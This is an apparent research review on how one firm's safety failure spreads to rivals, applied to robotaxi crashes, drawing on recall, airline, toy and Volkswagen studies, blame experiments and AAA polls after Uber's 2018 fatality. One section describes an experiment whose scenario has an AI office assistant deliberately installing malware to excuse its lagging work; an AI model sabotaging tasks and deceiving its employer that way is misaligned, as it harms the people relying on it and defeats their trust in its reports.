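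The averages also mix dangerous faults with trivial ones, since a car can be recalled for a problem with its audio system or its brakes. Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly (1981) found that severe recalls reduced sales of the recalled model but less severe ones did not. In 2010 Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator, and its shares fell 22% in two weeks. Guo takes that figure from news reports, and it isn't adjusted for movements in the wider market. One case proves little about the average recall, but it shows that an average near zero can hide very large losses.

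The recall studies therefore weaken the half of Karpoff's account that concerns customers. Putting customers at risk is not enough to bring a penalty, at least when the risk is small and the firm announces a repair at the same time. The studies provide no evidence about third parties, because a recalled car usually endangers both its owner and other road users.

### A passenger and a pedestrian

If a driverless taxi's software fails to recognise an obstacle and a passenger dies, Karpoff's account predicts that customers will leave, because any of them could have been that passenger. If the failure instead kills someone crossing the road, the account predicts that the company will pay damages and perhaps a fine but keep its customers.

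The difference could affect how the company spends its safety budget. Suppose a pedestrian's or passenger's death would cost $50m in damages and fines, and a passenger's death would cost another $150m in lost business. The company is considering two improvements, each costing $1m a year. Stronger doors would cut the yearly chance of a passenger's death by one percentage point, and a better night-time sensor would do the same for pedestrians. The doors would save the company $2m a year on average and the sensor $500,000, so it buys only the doors. It would buy the sensor too if damages and fines for a pedestrian's death came to more than $100m. These figures are invented, but any company that loses customers only over passengers' deaths will tend to put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'.

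Karpoff's distinction may be less sharp for autonomous vehicles. When an autonomous taxi fails to see a pedestrian, its passengers may well learn something about their own safety, because the same software has to notice trucks and concrete barriers. Self-interest would then be enough to make them leave, whereas a bank's customers learn nothing about the safety of their savings when it files a report wrongly. But if the pedestrian died because the vehicle was heavy and its front end was hard, a passenger might even feel safer inside it, and the distinction would apply in full.

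A company can also lose its permission to operate after a collision with a pedestrian, as Cruise did when its permit was suspended. The lost revenue would lower the value of a listed robotaxi company. A researcher who subtracted only fines, damages and repairs from the total fall in value would count this loss as a reputational penalty, even if passengers had stayed loyal. The threat of suspension could protect pedestrians more dependably than customers' disapproval, since most pedestrians are not customers.

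By contrast, the customer for a driver-assistance system is the car's owner, who is usually also the driver. When a car using one hits a stopped fire engine, both the customer and the fire crew are in danger, so an event study cannot show whose injury investors were worried about.

### When rivals lose and when they gain

A safety failure can also change the value of rival firms. As in the invented robotaxi market, rivals can gain customers who leave the firm at fault and lose customers who come to fear the product in general, and these two effects can cancel out.

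Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found a way to separate them. They measured how much each rival's market overlapped with that of the airline that had crashed, and then estimated a relationship of this form:

rival's abnormal return = a + b × overlap

A rival with no overlap can't pick up the crashed airline's passengers, so a measures the effect of fear alone. The number b measures how much better rivals do when they compete more directly. Bosch and colleagues found evidence both that passengers switched to close competitors and that the other airlines suffered a general loss. If a were −0.5% and b were 2%, to use invented values, an airline with no overlap would lose 0.5%, one with 25% overlap would break even, and one with 50% overlap would gain 0.5%.

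Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that the airline that crashed lost more as the death toll rose. Rivals' shares fell after large disasters but rose after crashes with few deaths. Apparently a small accident mostly moves passengers to other airlines, while a large one makes people reconsider flying itself. A robotaxi crash usually involves one or two victims, so by this pattern it would benefit rivals. But the public has had a century to get used to aircraft, and a single death may be much more alarming when the technology is new.

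Customers may also judge a product more by its type than by its maker. The clearest evidence comes from toys. In 2007 American regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before, mostly because of lead and mostly for toys made in China. The published study, *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012), puts the number at 212. Nearly four-fifths of the recalled toys were no longer actively on sale, and shops removed the rest, so any fall in sales came from what parents concluded about toys that had not been recalled.

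Freedman and colleagues followed monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007, with most attention to Christmas. They looked at three groups:

- Toys of the same type, from a firm that had recalled that type, sold about 30% less.
- Toys of other types from the same firm did not suffer any extra loss. They actually sold better than the toys of firms with no recalls.
- Toys from firms that had recalled nothing sold about 25% less than in 2005.

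So a firm with a clean record lost a lot of business, while a firm with a bad record lost little extra on its other products. Parents may have thought that a problem with a firm's painted trains was no evidence about its plush animals. They may also not have known which firm made which toys. A parent avoiding Mattel could easily have bought a Fisher-Price toy without realising that Mattel owns the brand. Freedman and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and add that large firms may have spent money to shift demand towards their unaffected toys.

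The 25% figure is the least certain of the three, because the scare affected the entire industry, leaving no unaffected toy firms for comparison, and toys go in and out of fashion quickly. A general slump in spending seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because book sales were flat and video-game sales rose by 43% between 2006 and 2007. A Harris poll of 2,565 adults that October also suggests that the recalls reduced demand, since 33% said they would buy fewer toys because of the recalls and 45% said they would avoid toys from China.

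Crafton, Hoffer and Reilly found a similar pattern in car sales. After a severe recall, sales fell for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other manufacturers, but not for the same manufacturer's other cars. The evidence from share prices is less consistent. Jarrell and Peltzman found that a carmaker's recall also hurt its competitors' shareholders, but Hoffer and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the analysis. Guo cites a 2021 study which found that a recall harmed competitors more when the recalling firm had a reputation for dependable products. Customers may reason that if even a careful firm got it wrong, the others are probably worse.

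If people judge by type of product, a fatal robotaxi crash could hurt every robotaxi company without hurting the other businesses of the developer's parent company. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising on Google, and few people would stop searching the web because of a collision. A start-up that makes only robotaxis has no other business to fall back on, although it also has less to lose in total.

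The largest measured loss to innocent rivals followed a case of deliberate cheating in the car industry. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software to pass emissions tests they should have failed. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared how US sales changed after the scandal at the other German carmakers and at non-German ones. It also estimated the damage in dollars, using a model of how buyers weigh price against a car's other qualities. American buyers valued the other German cars at an average of $2,057 less than before, and the spillover cut those firms' annual sales by 34.6%.

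In an earlier version, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart had lost sales of about 105,000 cars, worth $5.2bn, and traced the loss to several kinds of buyer behaviour. Some buyers moved away from Volkswagen (a loss of firm-level trust), which helped the other German firms. Others moved away from diesel engines (a loss of technology-level trust), which hurt any firm that sold them. The biggest effect was on collective reputation based on nationality, as buyers thought less of German carmakers as a group.

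Volkswagen's misconduct is hard to place in Karpoff's scheme. The exhaust harmed people who had never dealt with the company, but Volkswagen also lied to its customers, who had paid for cleaner cars than they got. The misconduct was deliberate, and buyers may generalise more readily from dishonesty than from an accident. The 34.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what a robotaxi crash would do to other robotaxi companies.

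Buyers in these cases grouped products in ways the firms had not chosen. Toy shoppers apparently grouped toys by type and perhaps by country of origin, while car buyers grouped cars by size in one case and by nationality in another. After a fatal crash, a careful robotaxi company's losses will depend partly on whether the public groups it with the company at fault. That group might also include cars that still need a driver.

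## Why people judge other machines by the one that failed

Psychologists have tested how readily people group machines together by telling participants that one machine has failed and asking what they expect of another. People generally expect other machines to repeat a machine's failure more than they expect other humans to repeat a human's. It is less clear whether they would also generalise from one company's machines to another's, because most of the experiments did not mention companies.

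### Algorithmic transference

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) named this tendency in *Algorithmic Transference*. The term means generalising from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm more than from one person's failure to another person. They tested it in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. All the studies were about government services such as welfare benefits.

The first study used a real news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. About half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and the rest read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get it wrong. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

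The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (4.81 and 4.30) and among 202 people with a background in technology (5.30 and 4.78). This half-point difference is modest. A randomly chosen reader of the version about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version roughly 60% of the time.

Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as alike. Psychologists have found that people tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. In one survey, 300 people placed other humans mostly inside their own group (5.34 out of 7) and algorithms well outside it (1.86). Another 502 people rated how similar either the algorithms or the people doing this kind of work are across different states. The ratings averaged 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, and this perceived similarity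 statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures.

Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored badly. The test did not cover everyday experience with AI, though, so regular robotaxi passengers might still learn to tell the companies apart.

The more uncomfortable people were with new technology, the more they generalised from one machine's failure to other machines. There was no clear effect among people whose discomfort was a little below average. Robotaxi passengers are probably more comfortable with technology than most residents of their city, so a rival's crash may do less harm to a careful company's ride numbers than to its chances of getting permission to operate somewhere new.

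In these studies, everyone who rated the Kentucky algorithm had first read about a mistake, so the gap could partly reflect a belief that algorithms get benefits wrong more often than people do. Longoni and colleagues tested this in Study 3 with 403 participants. Some of them read a note saying that states rely on different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. The note lowered the expected failure of another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the 4.45 for another person. If participants had simply distrusted all algorithms, the note should not have made a difference.

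The note also suggests another explanation for the whole effect, which is that people who hear that an algorithm failed in Arkansas may assume Kentucky bought the same or similar software. Expecting the same product to fail again is sensible and involves no judgment about algorithms in general. If every car in a robotaxi company's fleet runs the same software, passengers are right to treat one car's failure as evidence about the others, but they have less reason to apply it to a rival that wrote its own. Study 3 suggests that people might hold the failure less against such a rival. However, the note told participants both that the contractors were different and that the algorithms were dissimilar, so it is hard to know whether different contractors alone would have been enough.

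Human oversight removed the effect too. The 304 people in Study 5 read about wrong disability payments and then judged another state's system. They rated expected failure at 5.39 for another algorithm, 4.60 for another person, and 4.30 for an algorithm that assisted a person who made the final decision. A driver-assistance system gives a human a roughly similar role, while a robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat. People might therefore hold a robotaxi crash against other robotaxis more than against cars with a supervising driver. But a driver who must step in within a second or two has much less control than an official who reviews each case.

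Participants also said they would act on these expectations. In three more studies, those who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for benefits or consumer help from another agency that used an algorithm. The differences were between half a point and one point out of seven. In a further study, 200 people read about a failure in a Pennsylvania police department's efforts to prevent child abuse. Their trust in a Rhode Island police department that used the same kind of decision-maker was 2.52 after an algorithm's failure and 4.02 after a person's. The Rhode Island department had done nothing wrong, so its position is similar to that of a careful robotaxi company. However, some participants may have disliked the idea of an algorithm doing this work before they read about any failure.

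### A failing algorithm and a failing brand

Longoni and colleagues' Study 7 comes closest to separating trust in a firm from trust in a technology. Its 299 participants read about an algorithm, a person or a brand that had miscalculated unemployment benefits. They rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to fail, and whether algorithms or people had made the decisions.

| What failed | Expected failure of another (1 = unlikely, 7 = likely) | Who made the decisions (1 = algorithms, 7 = people) |
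|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 5.14 | 1.26 |
| A person | 4.46 | 6.78 |
| A brand | 4.21 | 5.97 |

People expected failure from another algorithm more than from another brand, by almost a full point. The difference between a person and a brand was not statistically significant. On the face of it, careful companies should suffer less from a rival's failure if the public hears that a particular company failed, rather than that a self-driving car did.

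The last column greatly weakens that conclusion. Participants thought that people were mainly responsible for the brand's mistake, so the study compared an algorithm with an organisation run by humans. It did not include a brand whose product is an algorithm, such as a robotaxi company.

Longoni and colleagues theorize that a scandal spreads more when the public attributes it to an algorithm than when it attributes it to people. By that reasoning, a crash that people blame on faulty software would hurt other robotaxi companies more than one they blame on managers who ignored warnings. An investigation that exposes bad management could therefore protect rivals, even if the vehicle behaved the same way on the road.

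Scandals can spread between brands even when no algorithm is involved. Roehm and Tybout (2006), cited by Longoni and colleagues, found that one company's scandal spreads when the company or the fault is typical of its industry. For instance, a scandal about the meat in Burger King's hamburgers could lower people's opinion of Wendy's. A crash by the best-known robotaxi company may therefore damage the industry more than the same crash by an obscure start-up.

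Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that people thought less badly of a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused harm. If this holds for robotaxis, and people also judge other companies' robotaxis by the one that failed, then automation shifts some of the damage from the company at fault to its competitors, which weakens each company's reason to be careful.

### From one bad AI to all AI

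Longoni and colleagues studied mistakes, whereas Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied deliberate wrongdoing in *The AI Double Standard*. In their experiments, participants read about an office assistant that intentionally downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. Some were told that the assistant was an AI and others that it was human. A comparison group read that the assistant had installed ordinary software and done its job, so the experiments can show how much the wrongdoing itself changed people's views.

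Participants made moral judgments, rating how likely the assistant and others like it were to do wrong things, such as breaking the law. They did not decide whether to buy or use anything.

| Whom participants rated | After ordinary work | After wrongdoing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Study 1: human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
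| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In Study 1, with 720 participants, one assistant's wrongdoing made people think worse of its whole group, whether the group consisted of chatbots or humans. The effect was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Study 2, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and people judged either AIs in general or humans in general. The wrongdoing damaged only the AIs' reputation.

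The result for humans changed between the two studies, but the result for AI hardly did, although "AIs in general" is a far broader group than chatbot assistants. People already know a great deal about humanity and have a fairly low opinion of it, so one dishonest human assistant does little to change that opinion. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people have too little experience of AI to hold such a settled view. If that is right, the effect should fade as AI becomes more familiar.

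Study 1 may be the better guide to how people react to a robotaxi crash, because robotaxis, like personal assistants, are a narrow group. People may also be just as ready to draw conclusions about taxi drivers from one bad driver. The deliberate sabotage is a bigger problem for the comparison, because people could reasonably take an AI's malice as a worse sign about other AIs than a failure to see a pedestrian.

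### Whom people blame for a crash

A company whose car has crashed will keep its customers if they blame someone else. Experiments on blame have produced conflicting results, largely because they describe different kinds of crash.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020) tested how people assigned blame when a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. One drove while the other monitored and could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

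The direction of that difference is better established than its size. The difference was about 17 points out of 100 in each of the first two studies, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read realistic newspaper articles.

Having a human in the car also reduced the blame on the machine and its maker. Participants gave the machine or its maker 75.6 points of blame when it drove alone and failed to avoid the pedestrian, but 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it and also failed to act. Awad and Levine worry that the public will under-react to faults in such cars, and that juries will put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix them. They suggest federal safety rules instead.

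The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) reports a study that found the opposite, with people blaming the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. The wording of the experiments may explain some of the disagreement. In one experiment of this kind, by Liu and Du, the automated system had a "malfunction" while the human was guilty of "inattentiveness". Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues criticise this difference in wording in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), and they kept the events identical in their own experiments at Cardiff University.

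In one study, 206 British participants considered six traffic incidents. Half read that the driver was an autonomous system with an impeccable safety record, and half read that it was an experienced human with an equally good record. Participants blamed the autonomous system more in five of the incidents. They blamed the human more when pedestrians stepped out from in front of a stopped bus. A human driver should guess that passengers who have just got off a bus may cross the road.

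In the first experiment, participants did not blame the autonomous system any more than the human driver for near misses. A second experiment, with 200 participants, varied how much warning a pedestrian gave before stepping into the road. In one version, the pedestrian faced the road and looked both ways first. In another, the pedestrian faced away and stepped backwards. Participants blamed human drivers more when there were clear warning signs and autonomous systems more when there were few. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people expect machines to react quickly and humans to anticipate, and blame each for failing at what it should do well. A robotaxi company can therefore expect the most blame for failures in sudden emergencies, which people think a computer should handle best.

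Zhang and colleagues also compared people's trust before and after the incidents. People who had trusted autonomous vehicles beforehand tended to trust the particular vehicle afterwards, with correlations of about 0.6. For human drivers, the correlations were between 0.12 and 0.29. Zhang and colleagues tentatively concluded that trust in one automated car depends mostly on trust in the technology, while people judge human drivers individually. But participants knew nothing about who had made the car, so they had little to judge it by except their view of the technology. The result might have been different if the car had come from a company they knew.

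Extra blame on the machine can also disappear once people learn more. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) gave 2,647 participants a vague account of a crash between one car and either a self-driving car or a taxi with a human driver. Participants initially blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0 points versus 59.8). The difference was no longer significant after they read details such as whether the driver or car could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it. Early news reports often leave out such details, so they may do the most damage to a self-driving car's reputation.

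Participants' judgments of the companies differed much more. They gave 68.4 points of blame to the company responsible for the self-driving car, but only 34.8 to the human driver's taxi company. They also gave 65.7 points to the self-driving car's manufacturer and 70.9 to its programmer, but only 21.1 to the human driver's instructor.

This seems to contradict Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's finding that a brand suffers less when an algorithm is at fault. One possible explanation is that a taxi driver takes blame that would otherwise fall on the company, but when a car drives itself, people look for another human to hold responsible. Blaming a company for a crash also differs from thinking less of its products, so the two results measure different things. Someone can hold a robotaxi company fully responsible for a death and still conclude that all robotaxis are dangerous, so heavy blame on that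 company does not show that its competitors will be unaffected.

People also blame parties other than the company. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020) asked 396 Australians about a car that hit a pedestrian. Participants blamed the manufacturer and the government more as the car's automation increased from none to partial to full. They blamed the person in the car less only when it was fully autonomous, so the person in a partly automated car still took much of the blame.

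Even passengers with no control over a vehicle may get some of the blame for harm it causes. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people held users of driverless cars and taxis responsible for harm because they expected users to foresee what might happen. A passenger who fears this blame has a reason to avoid robotaxis even if the cars endanger only pedestrians. That would give companies more reason to protect people outside the car, but there is no direct evidence that passengers think this way.

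*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) found that judges rated injuries as more serious when an autonomous vehicle caused them than when a human-driven vehicle caused identical ones. This could lead courts to award higher damages against manufacturers.

### The maker's name before a failure

People do distinguish between companies before anything has gone wrong. Celmer (2018), in *Performance Expectations of Branded Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed people about twelve car brands. They expected safer autonomous vehicles from brands they associated with words such as "integrity" and "secure", and less safe ones from brands they associated with "deceptive" and "harmful". They also expected less safety from brands they associated with "familiar", so being well known is not enough to make a brand trusted.

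Celmer also describes an earlier study by Carlson and colleagues (2013), in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle's abilities more if it came from a well-known brand than from an unknown one. Participants ranked statistics on the car's past performance first among 29 influences on their trust in autonomous vehicles. People say they want to judge a car by its own record, but they can do so only if companies or regulators publish records that ordinary people can compare.

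Trust in a brand could have two opposite effects after a crash. Customers who trust a careful company may believe its cars are different from the one that crashed. But a failure by a trusted company may alarm people more than one by a company with a poor reputation. In the study of car recalls, competitors suffered more when the recalling firm was known for dependability. Surveys taken before a failure cannot show which effect is stronger.

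A company's marketing can also affect how people react. De Freitas (2025) warns managers in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* that people lose trust in other AI systems after one fails, and put more blame on companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. A company can reduce its share of the blame by describing its product accurately, but it can't control how its competitors describe theirs.

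### What a direct test would look like

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have named the developer of a failed autonomous product and then measured trust in its named rivals. Study 7 came closest, but its brands were not AI companies. The crash experiments mostly left out the maker's name or called it "the company". There is good evidence that people generalise from one machine to another, and some evidence that they trust some makers more than others, but no direct evidence on how these two tendencies combine after a crash.

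A fairly simple experiment could measure how much trust one company loses because of another's crash. Some participants would read about a fatal crash by company A, some about the same crash by company B, and some about no crash. Everyone would then rate their trust in both companies. In an invented example, people who read about no crash rate each company at 60 out of 100, and those who read about A's crash rate A at 40 and B at 52. B loses eight points for a crash it didn't cause. A loses 20, and subtracting those eight leaves 12 that are specific to A. If A and B both fell to 40, people would be judging the technology and ignoring the maker.

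A fourth group could read about a crash by "a self-driving car", with no company named. If B lost more trust in this group than among people who read about A, naming the company at fault would protect its rivals. Another group could learn that A and B had developed their software separately, to test whether the note in Longoni and colleagues' Study 3 still works when it mentions only that the makers are different.

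The experiment would also have to follow people for longer. Participants in the existing studies typically read a short story and answered questions straight away, which may exaggerate an effect that would fade within weeks. After a real crash, people may hear about it repeatedly. Awad and Levine point out that emotional details, opinion articles and community leaders also influence the public's reaction. Polls taken after real crashes reflect some of these influences, and experiments can test whether a company's apology or cover-up changes people's minds.

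Finally, participants had nothing to lose by giving a low rating. A better test would offer them a free ride with A, B or an ordinary taxi, and record which they chose. Someone who trusts B a little less after A's crash may still take B's car if it arrives ten minutes sooner.

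## Uber's 2018 fatality and public fear of driverless cars

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. AAA had asked American drivers three months earlier whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and it asked again that spring. These polls measured fear before and after a real death, which the experiments on blame and trust did not. Fear clearly rose, but it is much harder to tell how much of the rise was due to Uber, and whether people lost trust in the company or in self-driving cars generally.

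### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across its path, away from any crosswalk. It was night, the road was lit, and the car was travelling at about 45 mph.

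| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Kept its speed |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Kept its speed |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
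| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Held off emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed Herzberg's classification. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it assigned no likely destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and needed to track them continuously to predict that they would cross.

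The car had room to stop. It was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop a car going 45 mph in roughly 75 feet.

Uber had deliberately restricted emergency braking. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software slowed the car only gently, although hard braking would have softened the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

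The car depended on the operator behind the wheel to avoid the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

### What investigators concluded about Uber

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The board attributed these failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs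 and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely checked the footage. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The self-driving unit also had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan.

Most of these were Uber's own decisions. Anyone who read the findings had good reason to distrust Uber more than its competitors. But the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, twenty months after the crash, so the drivers AAA polled in spring 2018 knew far less about why Herzberg had died.

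Uber had by then changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history and braked as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It told investigators that the new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

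### What happened to the operator and to Uber

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

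Criminal punishment therefore fell on the human supervisor, not the company. Participants in Awad and Levine's experiments also blamed the human more when both human and machine had made mistakes. But prosecutors have to prove particular offences, so their decisions are a poor measure of whom the public blamed.

Some of Uber's business partners stayed with it after the crash. In April 2019 Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1bn in Uber's self-driving unit, valuing it at $7.25bn. In December 2020 Uber gave the unit and $400m to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, in return for a stake in the company. Uber was reducing its losses during the pandemic and the unit was years from making a profit, so the sale is weak evidence that damage to Uber's reputation hurt the business. The unit was still testing its cars and had few paying passengers to lose.

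### Fear before and after the crash

The share of American drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after Uber's fatal crash in 2018, according to AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018). Fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%, although they had been the quickest to accept the technology. Almost two-thirds of adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving car.

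The ten-point rise looks less dramatic beside AAA's earlier results. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reports that 78% of drivers were afraid in early 2017. Fear then fell by 15 points within a year, and even after Herzberg's death it was lower than at the start of 2017. The crash is still the most obvious explanation for the sudden reversal, but the size of the earlier drop makes it risky to attribute all ten points to one event.

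Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, used five keywords to collect more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crash, and compared their sentiment. The share of tweets about self-driving or autonomous technology that were negative rose from 14% to 46%. Among tweets about Uber, the negative share rose from 19% to 30% and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

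The roughly threefold gap may overstate how much more goodwill the technology lost than the firm, because many tweets about Uber concern ordinary rides and fares, which would dilute any reaction to the crash. People have less reason to mention self-driving cars when there has been no incident. Sentiment analysis also tends to treat words such as "killed" as negative, so someone who only shares the news can add to the negative count without having changed their mind. The gap was narrower on Penmetsa and colleagues' combined score of positive and negative language, which fell by 11% for self-driving technology and 6% for Uber.

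### A Tesla crash five days later

On 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver. Tesla confirmed a week later that Autopilot had been on. The AAA poll came after both crashes, and Penmetsa and colleagues treated the two together, so neither source can show the effect of the Uber crash alone.

To separate the effects of the two crashes, a pollster would have needed to ask the question in the few days between them, or to compare people who had heard of only one. Even that might miss part of the effect, because people who would dismiss one death as bad luck may see a pattern in two within a week. The crashes together may therefore have caused more fear than their separate effects combined.

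The overlap also makes it hard to separate trust in a company from trust in the technology. AAA's question named no company, so someone who blamed each company for its own crash might still have told AAA that self-driving vehicles frightened them.

The effect of an earlier Tesla crash on public opinion is easier to isolate. In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida, and the news broke on 30 June. The consulting firm AlixPartners had surveyed Americans a few weeks before the news, and it surveyed more than 1,500 in mid-July. Lienert reports in *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* that interest in self-driving fell by about three percentage points, while awareness of the technology rose by about ten, to between 81% and 85%. If both samples were about the same size, chance alone could produce a three-point difference. Boston Consulting Group's survey that July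 also found no significant change in opinion over the previous year.

The crash therefore made many people aware that self-driving technology existed but put off few of them, if any. It also did not obviously damage trust in the kind of firm involved. AlixPartners found that consumers still trusted Silicon Valley companies such as Tesla more than traditional carmakers to supply self-driving technology.

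The larger reaction in 2018 fits poorly with Karpoff's account, in which customers respond more strongly to harm to customers than to harm to strangers, because the Florida victim was a Tesla owner and Herzberg was a pedestrian. But the surveys asked about interest in one case and fear in the other, and there were two deaths in 2018. Survey answers also don't measure lost business.

### How long the fear lasted

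AAA kept asking drivers about self-driving vehicles. The results for 2019 and 2020 come from AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Reluctance Still High Regarding Self-Driving Vehicles*, those for 2021 to 2024 from Teslarati (2024), and those for 2025 from My Central Oregon's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*. A dash marks a figure missing from these reports.

| Poll | Afraid | Unsure | Would trust it |
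|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – | – |
| Late 2017 | 63% | – | – |
| Spring 2018, after the crashes | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| 2019 | 71% | – | – |
| 2020 | – | 28% | 12% |
| 2021 | 54% | – | – |
| 2022 | 55% | – | – |
| 2023 | 68% | – | – |
| 2024 | 66% | – | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The crashes raised the share of drivers who were afraid for at least a year, but that effect had gone by 2021. The share willing to trust the technology, however, kept falling after 2018 and in 2025 was still below its level just after the crashes. The two measures differ because more drivers said they were unsure. Their number quadrupled between 2018 and 2020, which suggests that AAA may have changed how it offered that answer. Among drivers who gave a definite answer, 78% were afraid in 2018 and 82% in 2025. The apparent recovery by 2021 may therefore reflect a change in the survey more than a change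 in drivers' attitudes.

Fear rose by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 polls, more than it did after Herzberg's death or between any other consecutive polls. AAA published the 2023 result in March, seven months before Cruise's crash in San Francisco, so that crash cannot explain the increase, and fear can evidently rise sharply without a single famous death.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports a more consistent set of surveys. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity that AAA set up, surveyed about 2,000 people a year, kept its definitions the same throughout, and showed respondents a video explaining the levels of automation. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers' trust in driver assistance rose while their trust in self-driving cars fell. They also became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis,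 buses and private cars, but more comfortable with fully automated trains.

In 2025, 81% of these drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car might malfunction, compared with 47% for a car with driver assistance, so they were not turning against automation in general. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis, including reports of cars driving past stopped school buses, may have contributed to the decline. The Tempe crash is an unlikely cause, since the surveys began a year after it.

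The foundation also identified 316 drivers who had answered both near the start and near the end of the period. More than half of those who had first preferred one of the two highest levels of automation later chose a lower level. Part of that shift is inevitable, because someone who starts at the top can only move down, and nearly half of those who had first wanted no automation later chose some.

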